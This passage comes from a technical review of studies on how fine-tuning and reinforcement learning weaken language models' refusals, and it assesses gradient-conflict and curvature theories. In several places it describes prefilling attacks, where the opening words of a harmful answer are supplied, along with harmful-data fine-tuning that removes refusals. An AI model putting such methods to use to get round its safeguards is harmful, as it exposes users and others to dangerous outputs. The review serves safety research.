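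In Chen and colleagues' experiments, supervised training avoided severe forgetting only when the answers came from a recent version of the model. Training on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but there was little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Fraser and colleagues had found that a small Llama model lost less safety when it learned from its own answers, even though it wrote them all in advance. That experiment used only a few passes through instruction data, so the results may differ because of the amount of training as well as the task.

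Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer another explanation. They find that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from its original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. Many models can solve a task equally well, and on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one whose answers stay close to the original model's. Supervised training uses answers from outside the model, which may be far from its own.

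Chen and colleagues found partial support for this. In their experiments with two small models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. But training a model on another model's answers sometimes produced a larger KL divergence than training it on its own, yet caused less forgetting. In a simple simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from the model's existing behaviour.

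These studies don't establish what happens to refusals. Zhu and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks, but only in an average with other tasks. By that average, reinforcement learning caused the most forgetting when models were trained on instruction-following, and instruction data also most often weaken refusals in supervised fine-tuning.

### Direct tests on harmful requests

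In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used five sets of harmful requests to test models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised training. They conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can improve reasoning without reducing safety.

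The average includes models that had little safety to lose. Results on the largest test, 1,000 requests from BeaverTails, show the difference:

| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
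| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (two versions) | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% |

The large improvements came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most of the requests harmfully before reinforcement learning. All three instruction-tuned models became somewhat more harmful afterward, and the 32-billion-parameter model's rise of 5.8 points is too large to attribute to the choice of requests. On the four smaller tests, that model's rate of harmful answers changed by no more than 2.5 points. Reinforcement learning did far less damage than the two supervised runs, but the results do not establish that it left safety unchanged.

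The comparison also did not isolate the training method, because OpenThinker and s1.1 are public models that other developers trained on different data. Supervised training on school mathematics often leaves refusals mostly intact too. Among the models that Cao and colleagues tested, it weakened refusals only in OLMo-2-13B. The comparison lacked a supervised control run on the same mathematics problems that Cho and colleagues used for reinforcement learning.

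Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, each kind of answer has a probability proportional to

π_ref(answer) × exp(success / β),

where success is the chance that this kind of answer earns the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If success and safety are statistically independent, the average safety of the answers does not change. If they are related, it can change a great deal. Suppose that a model refuses a request 90% of the time, only complying earns the reward, and β is 0.5. The probability of complying then rises from 10% to 0.1e² / (0.9 + 0.1e²), or about 45%.

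Whether reinforcement learning preserves refusals therefore depends on what it rewards. The formula also applies only to requests that appear in training. Mathematics training contains no harmful requests, so its effect on refusals depends on how the model generalises, which the theory does not cover.

In Olmo 3's complete training pipeline, Latif and colleagues found that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the Instruct models and the Think models, which reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench. DPO raised the Instruct models' rate even though its data included safety prompts. On SORRY-Bench, the Think model gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of requests after supervised training and 7.6% after the final stage. On AILuminate, its rate rose from 13.8% to 15.3% between the same stages. Both the data and the training method changed at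 every stage, so these figures cannot separate their effects.

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken safety comes from models trained to use a search engine. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on factual questions. They rewarded the models for correct final answers and for following a format that alternated reasoning with searches. On ordinary harmful requests, however, refusal scores stayed within one point of the original models'. The trained Qwen models often responded to these requests with a safe search, such as one for the legal consequences of a crime.

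The result changed when the researchers prompted the models to search before they could refuse. The original models also became less safe under this test, but the trained models did much worse and often made several harmful searches in a row. Yang and colleagues report that search safety fell by as much as 68.6% in Qwen models and 69.6% in Llama models, relative to the instruction-tuned versions. Over 200 training steps, the models got better at answering factual questions while their searches under this test became less safe.

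Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A search that closely matches the user's question is more likely to find the answer, so training favours it. When the request is harmful, the same habit produces a harmful search. The original safety training had taught the models to refuse or redirect such requests in conversation, but not how to search safely. An ordinary refusal test would have missed the problem. The study did not include a supervised comparison, so it does not show whether teaching the same skill with worked examples would have done more or less damage.

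## Whether the gradients oppose each other, and how harm can occur without opposition

If gradient conflict explains why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, the user-task and safety gradients should point in opposing directions while the refusals weaken. Yi and colleagues compared the two gradients for user data with different shares of harmful examples. The last column of the table adds a calculation of how many times longer one gradient must be than the other to meet the cosine condition in PCGrad's second theorem.

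| Share of harmful examples | Cosine similarity | Length ratio required |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | No ratio is enough |
| 25% | −0.05 | 40 |
| 50% | −0.09 | 22 |
| 75% | −0.13 | 15 |
| 100% | −0.16 | 12 |

With no harmful examples, the cosine was slightly positive. It fell steadily as the share of harmful examples rose, which makes sense because those examples teach the model to comply with requests it had learned to refuse. Yi and colleagues conclude that purely harmless data do not conflict with safety. Their measurements therefore support conflict as an explanation for the effect of poisoned data, but not for the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning.

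The gradients conflict only mildly even when all the user's data are harmful. Their cosine is −0.16, so the component opposing the safety gradient makes up only 2.6% of the user gradient's squared length.

PCGrad's guarantee requires cos φ ≤ −Φ, where Φ = 2k/(1 + k²) if one gradient is k times as long as the other. A cosine of −0.16 therefore meets the condition only if k is at least 12. Among the reinforcement learning tasks that Wu, Samanta and colleagues compared, the largest ratio was about 6. A model that already refuses reliably may have a very short safety gradient, so a ratio of 12 or even 40 is possible. But the immediate harm from conflict is proportional to the length of each gradient, so a short safety gradient also keeps that harm small. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so PCGrad might still help where they fail.

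### Forgetting with nearly perpendicular gradients

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, the study that trained a Llama model on pairs of objectives in both orders, provides eight more measurements. During the second round of DPO, the researchers compared the current gradient with the gradient of the first objective on a fixed batch of examples. The average cosine similarities ranged from −0.007 to 0.028.

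On HH-RLHF, the average cosine between the gradients was −0.004 when helpfulness came second and −0.007 when harmlessness did. Yet the second round of training weakened the earlier objective in both orders, and more so when harmlessness came second. At a cosine of −0.007, PCGrad's condition would hold only if one gradient were almost 290 times as long as the other. The researchers infer that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the forgetting. They call this evidence suggestive because they measured gradients only for the LoRA weights and compared them with a single fixed batch. Each average also comes from only five to eight points in training.

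The second round's change to the LoRA matrices was also nearly perpendicular to the matrices as they stood after the first round. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison is mostly with random starting values, and almost any update would be perpendicular to those. LoRA normally starts with B at zero and A at random values. For the rank and layers in this study, the random values alone would have a length of about 48.9, and the reported lengths after the first round were 48.8 to 49.4.

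### A different safety loss, a different answer

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, found much stronger conflict when they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, a harmless dataset. In many layers, the cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients was below −0.3 throughout training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also report that safety and task gradients often lie in negatively correlated subspaces.

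The choice of safety loss could explain much of the disagreement. A common choice is the loss on refusals, which falls as refusals become more likely. Wu and colleagues instead use a contrastive loss:

L_safe = L(refusals) − L(harmful answers).

The gradient of the contrastive loss is g_refusal − g_harmful. Harmless data can conflict with this gradient without opposing refusals, if training on the data also makes harmful answers more likely. Suppose that g_refusal and g_harmful are perpendicular and equally long, and that the user gradient has a cosine of 0.02 with the first and 0.5 with the second. Its cosine with the contrastive gradient is then (0.02 − 0.5)/√2, or −0.34, so the same model and data show strong conflict under the contrastive loss but none under the refusal loss.

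Wu and colleagues found that the loss on harmful answers fell while the model trained only on Alpaca. They call this alignment between the task and harmful directions the root cause of the model's decline in safety. But the loss could fall without the model becoming more likely to comply. Most tokens in a long answer come after the model has begun to comply, and training on Alpaca could make those later tokens more predictable by teaching a general style of answering.

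The contrastive loss does have an advantage, because whether a model refuses depends on how likely refusal is compared with compliance. The loss on refusals alone doesn't measure how likely compliance is. A loss on only the first few tokens of each answer would more closely reflect whether the model refuses or complies.

Strong conflict also coincided with a small loss of safety in this experiment. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 33.1% of test requests, up from 30.9%. The rate rose more in Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 40.5%.

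Yi and colleagues' method uses a third safety loss, the KL divergence between the original model's answers to safety prompts and the current model's. The original model minimizes this loss, so its safety gradient is zero. After a first step at learning rate r, if the user gradient has hardly changed, the dot product of the user and safety gradients is approximately −r g_uᵀHg_u, where H is the curvature of the KL loss. This value cannot be positive, so any first step that changes the answers to safety prompts produces a conflict, whatever the user's data contain, and a negative cosine under this loss mainly shows that the model has changed from the original.

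### What a small cosine can hide

Random variation between batches pulls the measured cosine between two gradients towards zero. Each batch gives the average gradient plus noise, and independent noise lengthens both gradients without changing their expected dot product. If noise makes up 90% of each gradient's squared length, a true cosine of −0.5 appears as about −0.05.

The safety gradient may be less noisy than this. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) compares the safety gradient from one example with the average over a batch and finds that they span very similar subspaces in every model tested. However, two gradients can lie in the same subspace and still point in different directions, so the result does not show how much noise remains in the cosine. If only the user gradient is noisy, a true cosine of −0.5 appears as −0.16.

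Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that cosines over billions of weights come out near zero, so a relationship confined to a few important weights may not show in the overall cosine. Two random vectors over the 84 million LoRA weights in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* would typically have a cosine of about ±0.0001. By that standard, a cosine of −0.007 is large. But gradients vary along far fewer directions than there are weights, so chance alone can produce larger cosines than this calculation suggests.

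Yi and colleagues and *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* both used LoRA. Training in those experiments changes only the LoRA weights, so the gradients for those weights are the right ones to compare. They may not represent full fine-tuning, which usually does more damage. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) suggests that the two methods change weights differently. It compares the weight changes from safety training with the main directions in the original weight matrices. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't involve a later task, so it can't show how much two tasks' gradients would conflict.

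The optimiser can also turn compatible gradients into a harmful step. Yi and colleagues train with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Suppose the user gradient is (3, 1) and the safety gradient is (1, −2). Their dot product is 1, so plain gradient descent would lower both losses. AdamW's first step lowers both weights by almost the same amount, which raises the safety loss. A better measurement would compare the safety gradient with the step the optimiser takes.

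### Fine-tuning on the examples with the least conflict

Guo and colleagues tested the prediction that data free of conflicting examples should leave refusals intact. They chose 100 low-conflict examples from Alpaca by each of two published methods. The first method ranks examples by how closely their gradients match the gradient from a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, and here the researchers kept the least similar. The second looks for harmless examples that are outliers, and the researchers kept those at the opposite end of its ranking. They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs):

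| Model | Before | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 safety examples added | 0% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 added | 0% | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Random examples raised the ASR by an average of 72 points. The first method's low-conflict examples raised it by 52 points, so avoiding the most conflicting gradients prevented a little over a quarter of the damage. The second method's examples raised it by 64 points, and they did more damage than random examples to the model with 10,000 added safety examples, though only by 7 points. Chance may account for much of that difference, because Guo and colleagues' main experiment, which also used 100 Alpaca examples, gave results up to 4 points away from those in the last column.

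Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much safety is lost but is not necessary for the loss. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Neither method measures opposition to the gradient of refusals, and "least conflict" means only that an example ranks low within Alpaca, so the chosen examples may still have conflicted with safety. However, the result is strong evidence against the narrower idea that a few conflicting outliers cause most of the damage.

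### Gradient length and direction

The length of an example's gradient can predict damage without any reference to safety. Bach and colleagues measured the gradient of every example in Dolly, then fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples with the longest gradients, 3,000 with gradients closest to the median length, or 3,000 at random:

| Model | ASR before | Median length | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
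| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

The examples with the longest gradients tended to be short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the expected answer was much shorter than the model would normally write. Bach and colleagues also report that limiting gradient length during training was not enough to protect safety. The kind of example therefore matters as well as the size of the step. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model lost less safety when it trained on its own answers, which had a familiar form.

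Bach and colleagues then tested whether longer gradients were more closely aligned with the direction from the safety-trained weights back to the pretrained ones. To avoid losing the signal among billions of weights, they used only the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most in each part of the network they examined. In one part of Qwen's final layer, the average cosine with this direction was 0.119 for the longest gradients and 0.104 for those of median length. In part of Llama's final layer, the figures were 0.104 and 0.102. Middle layers showed no meaningful difference. The two groups of examples had very different effects on refusals, but their gradients were almost equally aligned with the direction back to the pretrained weights.

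Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without reversing the weight changes from safety training. *AsFT* (2025) compares the safety vector of Llama-2-7B with the weight change from fine-tuning on harmful data. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0001, even though such data train the model to stop refusing. The model also stayed safe under much larger movements along the safety vector than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, where the safety loss rises quickly.

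In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked this movement during fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B to find three directions in the weights: one from DPO on safety data, and two from supervised training on harmful answers. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 examples from Dolly and measured how far it moved along each direction. It moved steadily along both harmful directions, but its movement along the safety direction stayed near zero.

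At first, the model moved quickly along the harmful directions while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that moderate movement had little effect on safety until the model left a region where refusals were stable.

This evidence does not establish that the movement was specifically harmful. Wang and colleagues found the harmful directions through supervised training on answers, and fine-tuning on Dolly is the same kind of training, so the two may share changes in format or style that have little to do with harm. Comparing the movement with a direction from supervised training on unrelated harmless data would help to test this.

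### How curvature can create harm

Even if the gradients for instruction tuning and safety training start out perpendicular, instruction tuning can still harm safety if its steps are large enough for curvature to matter or if a conflict develops as the weights change.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of the second possibility. They measure safety by the average log-probability of ideal answers and assume that the starting model already gives the ideal distribution of answers. The safety gradient is then zero at the start, so there is no initial conflict. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the safety loss rises by approximately

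½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. F measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's answers to safety prompts. Directions in which F is large are sensitive, and movement in other directions does little immediate harm.

If only a few directions are sensitive, a random update should barely move the weights along them. With n weights, an average of 1/n of a random update's squared length lies along each direction, so about d/n lies in a sensitive subspace of d dimensions. For 1,000 sensitive dimensions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 8 million. Springer and colleagues prove that a random update of length η raises the safety loss by an expected η²Tr(F)/(2n), apart from higher-order terms, where Tr(F) is the total curvature in all directions.

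Harmless fine-tuning nevertheless weakens refusals, so its updates can't be behaving like random ones. Springer and colleagues explain this with what they call the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* Almost all the curvature of the safety loss lies in a small number of directions. Each of these has a curvature of at least λ.
2. *Initial orthogonality.* The task gradient g starts almost perpendicular to those sensitive directions. The part of g that lies among them has a length of at most ε.
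3. *Curvature coupling.* As training moves the weights, the task gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. If P selects the sensitive part of a vector and H_u is the curvature of the user's loss, the condition is |F^½PH_ug| ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The third part supplies the mechanism. Let t be training time, which for small steps is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In early training, the change in the weights is

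θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²H_ug.

The first term is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, so it contributes little harm. The second arises because the gradient turns during training, and its component along the sensitive directions grows as t². The safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so the loss should grow as t⁴. If smaller corrections are ignored, the lower bound is γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16.

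A network with two weights, a and s, shows how this works. The user's loss is −a + a·s and the safety loss is 5s², so only s affects safety. Both weights start at zero, where the user gradient is (−1, 0), so training first increases a and leaves s unchanged. Once a is positive, lowering s also reduces the user's loss, because that loss contains the term a·s. By time t, a is about t and s is about −t²/2.

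The safety loss grows 16-fold, from about 0.000125 at t = 0.1 to about 0.002 at t = 0.2. By then the cosine between the gradients is about −0.2. There was no conflict at the start, so a developer who checked only the first step would have missed the later conflict.

### Limits of the fourth-power law

Under a fourth-power law, there is almost no harm at first and the acceleration comes later, although Springer and colleagues present their law as an explanation for rapid collapse. If the task gradient already overlaps the sensitive directions, movement along them grows in proportion to t and the harm grows as t², which is faster than t⁴ for small t. The law gives only a lower bound, so the actual harm could grow faster than it predicts.

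The proof has a more serious gap. The approximation for the safety loss has an error that may be as large as a constant times t³. With that error, the bound is

γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³,

for some constant C. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴. If γ²/8 and C are both 1, the bound at t = 0.1 is 0.0001 − 0.001, which is negative and guarantees nothing. The bound becomes positive only at larger t, where the early-training approximations may no longer hold. Springer and colleagues state the fourth-power result without resolving this problem. It holds in the example above because the safety loss there, 5s², has no cubic error.

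A small change to the example shows that a model can meet the condition with almost no harm to safety. Let the safety loss be 5(s + a²/2)². Its curvature at the start is the same, so the model still meets all three parts of the condition with the same values. But the safe region now bends in the same direction as the training path, so s stays close to −a²/2 and the safety loss at t = 0.1 is less than a billionth. The turning of the task gradient causes harm only if the safe region does not bend with it.

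An appendix to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* considers sensitive directions that rotate during training. It requires the coupling to be stronger than the effect of the rotation, which rules out this second example. The main theorem does not include that requirement, and the appendix version still has the cubic error.

The assumption of an ideal starting model also limits the theory. The released Llama model that Guo and colleagues tested complied with 6.2% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, so its answers were not ideal. If the safety gradient is not zero, the theory needs a first-order term, and fine-tuning could raise or lower the safety loss from the first step. The weaker assumption that Springer and colleagues offer still requires the safety gradient to be zero. They could avoid the problem by defining the starting model's own answers as ideal, but the theory would then describe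 how far the answers drift, which is not always a loss of safety.

### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues tested the first part of their condition by estimating F from 100 safe answers to harmful prompts. They estimated it separately for each weight matrix, after compressing the matrix's gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The curvature fell sharply after the first few directions. However, 100 gradients can span at most 100 dimensions, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 directions would show no curvature regardless of the data, and only the decline among the first 100 is informative.

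Guo and colleagues made a more useful comparison, between safety prompts and science questions. The strongest direction held 49% of the curvature in the top 64 directions for safety, and 27% for science. This supports the idea that safety is unusually concentrated, but the same directions may also serve other purposes. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that, in five Llama and Qwen models, the subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. If that is generally true, ordinary tasks may overlap the sensitive directions from the first step, contrary to the second part of the condition.

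Springer and colleagues next asked whether movement in sensitive directions predicts harm. They fine-tuned two small models on several data sets and gave each result an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, calculated from compressed weight changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more harmful answers:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
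|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples with gradients like harmful data | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests and answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

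With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and openly harmful data had high overlap scores, while SAMSum, random Alpaca examples and GSM8K had lower ones. But the score predicted harm poorly among the harmless datasets. It did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the others, although the selected examples made Llama as harmful as bad medical advice did. It also grouped GSM8K with the safer data, although GSM8K made Qwen almost as harmful as the selected Alpaca examples did. With LoRA, overlap showed no clear relationship to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that random compression may have hidden some of the overlap, and that LoRA may require a measure of curvature coupling.

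Even if the overlap score predicted harm perfectly, it could not confirm the proposed mechanism. It measures how far the final weights moved in sensitive directions, but the task gradient might have pointed in those directions from the start. The results also do not support the claim that harm is unavoidable, since Llama's harmfulness score did not rise after LoRA training on SAMSum or GSM8K.

Testing the mechanism requires measurements over time. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the median rise in compliance with harmful requests doubled between 200 and 400 examples, whereas a fourth-power law predicts a sixteenfold increase. Wang and colleagues found that safety fell slowly and then quickly, which seems closer to the theory, but movement along their harmful directions was fastest at the start and then slowed. Neither study measured the log-probability of safe answers during the first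 few steps, so neither directly tests the law.

The condition needs only the product H_ug, which a researcher can estimate without computing the whole matrix H_u. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the necessary curvature takes too much computation for large models, but that is true only of the whole matrix. To estimate the product, the researcher calculates the task gradient, moves the weights a very small distance along it, and calculates the gradient again on the same data. The change in the gradient, divided by the distance moved and multiplied by the length of the original gradient, approximates H_ug. Repeating this for harmless data sets that do and do not weaken refusals would show whether stronger coupling goes with greater harm.

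## Whether lost refusals are erased or only bypassed

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then start its answer with a refusal. Models already learn much of this recognition in pretraining. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models' activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety training mainly adds a link from recognising harm to refusing. If later training erases that link, it has literally overwritten safety training, even if the model still recognises harm.

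A model without safety training is therefore the right comparison. If the link survives fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model should have stronger internal signals for refusal than the comparison model, relearn refusals from fewer examples and respond more to a prompt that encourages refusal. If the link is gone, it should have none of these advantages.

### Recognising harm and preparing to refuse

Cao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. They applied the probes unchanged to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data. They used the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer, which is part of the fixed markers that separate turns in a chat.

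Measured at the end of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests in every fine-tuned model was 97 to 113% of the original. This includes a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. On requests from unfamiliar sources, models with weakened refusals retained a median of 84% of the separation. The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but base models can too, so this doesn't show that safety training survived.

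Just before the answer, however, models whose compliance had risen by at least 10 points kept a median of only 38% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the other models. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those a model complied with had moved furthest.

The signal at this position is closer to a readiness to refuse than to recognition of harm. In the original models, the probe at this position flagged 47 to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged 1 to 6%. The decline in this signal is therefore largely another measure of the loss of refusals.

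When the researchers fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models, the median separation before the answer rose from 38% to 67%. About half of the apparent loss came from fine-tuning rearranging information that a new probe could still detect. The rest may be a real weakening. However, fine-tuning also weakened a probe for the length of the request, so some of the change at this position is not specific to harm.

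### The route from recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts the last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. They first measured curvature by estimating the Fisher matrix for each part of the network from the gradients of refusals to 100 harmful prompts. They define sharpness as the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sensitive direction.

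Safety curvature was especially concentrated in a few directions near the output. In the second-to-last layer, the strongest direction held 72% of the curvature in the top 64 directions, compared with 22% for science questions. Safety training lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's output projection, the matrix that writes the result of the feed-forward block. The corresponding increase for a model trained on science questions was a factor of 1.2.

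Losing refusals could cause the rise in sharpness, rather than the reverse. The estimate uses gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, which are small when the model gives refusal a high probability. For a choice between two tokens, the squared gradient with respect to their scores is 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the refusal token. If p falls from 90% to 66.5%, the squared gradient grows by a factor of 11.2, even without any special change in the last layer. That effect alone would tend to raise sharpness throughout the network, but the middle layers became flatter.

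Guo and colleagues next used a logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the activations after an earlier layer. This gives the scores, or logits, that each token would get if the network stopped there. At each layer ℓ they calculated a margin:

m_ℓ = (highest score of a refusal token) − (highest score of a compliance token).

Before fine-tuning, the safety-trained model's refusal score overtook its compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal remains but is outweighed by the compliance signal. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning. If refusal scores also rise in a model without safety training, the remaining signal may not come from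 safety training at all.

Activation patching tests whether these activations affect the outcome. The researchers ran the safety-trained and fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompt, copied the safety-trained model's activations after one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the remaining layers run. They measured the effect as

(patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (safety-trained margin − fine-tuned margin),

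so 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for refusing. Patching after the final layer restored 96.9%, and the reverse patch made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

This result is only weak evidence of where the fault lies. The activations after the final layer include the contributions of every earlier layer, and only the final normalisation and output matrix remain to be applied, so patching them would restore most of the margin wherever the fault lay. Patches at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that later layers pushed the model back towards compliance. However, those layers also use the unpatched activations of earlier tokens, so the push may not have started in them.

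Cao and colleagues found signs of a fault earlier in the network. Between 30% and 69% of the way through, the activations of models that lost refusals diverged from those of models that kept them. Most of these models used LoRA on the attention matrices alone, which leaves the feed-forward output projections unchanged. Refusals can therefore weaken without changing the weights that Guo and colleagues emphasise, although the curvature at those weights could still rise as their inputs change. Copying only the last layer's weights from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one would test the last-layer explanation more directly.

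### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the start of an answer matters so much because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On the text of harmful answers, chat models' predictions differed from those of their base models much more over the first few tokens than later.

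If someone supplies the first words of a harmful answer, a chat model often continues it. Five such tokens raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate (ASR) to 42.1%, and forty raised it to 57.0%. Supplying these words clearly bypasses the refusal, because it changes no weights. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that recognition of harm also persists in the middle of a harmful answer. When researchers reinsert the marker for the assistant's turn, probes detect this recognition strongly there, but much less in the answer's own tokens.

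Supplying a refusal as the opening has the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues began the answers of fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B models with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and took the resulting drop in ASR as evidence that the models' safety representations were intact. But Qi and colleagues had seen similar drops in base models, using five different openings:

| Model | ASR, no set opening | ASR, refusal opening |
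|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 68.6% | 2.1–16.4% |
| Gemma-7B base | 85.4% | 1.0–14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 safety examples, then 100 from Alpaca | 85.7% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 safety examples, then 100 from Alpaca | 59.6% | 2.1% |

Models learn in pretraining that when a text starts with an apology, a refusal usually follows, so the drop does not prove that safety training survived. The difference between the two Llama-3.1 models is better evidence. They had the same later training, but the apologetic opening worked much better in the one with more safety training, which suggests that some of that safety training remained. That model was also safer without the opening, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

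If refusals depend on the first few tokens of an answer, protecting those tokens during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that strongly limits changes to the first five tokens and only weakly limits changes to the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmless SAMSum summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the new loss, the ASR rose to only 3.2%, and the quality of the summaries hardly fell. Much of the damage to safety therefore came from changes to the first few tokens.

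### Attempts to make refusals deeper

Ordinary safety data give a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People rarely write example answers that start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that the training signal weakens at later tokens.

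Qi and colleagues used 256 examples to give a model the missing practice in refusing after a harmful start. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The new model also lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

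Bach and colleagues showed that ordinary safety training does shift later tokens away from harmful answers, but too weakly to stop them. At each step, they took the tokens that the chat model scored lower than the base model did, and lowered the chat model's scores further in proportion to the difference. This cut the attack success rate after four supplied tokens from 47.5% to 0.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with small changes on most general benchmarks.

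Preference training can also strengthen that effect. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

Varied refusals may also last longer. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on safety data ranging from one fixed refusal sentence to answers in ten styles. During later training on Alpaca, models trained on the narrower data lost safety faster, even when they started from the same safety score. The training and test prompts came from the same set, so the result may not extend to new kinds of request.

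### Relearning from a few examples

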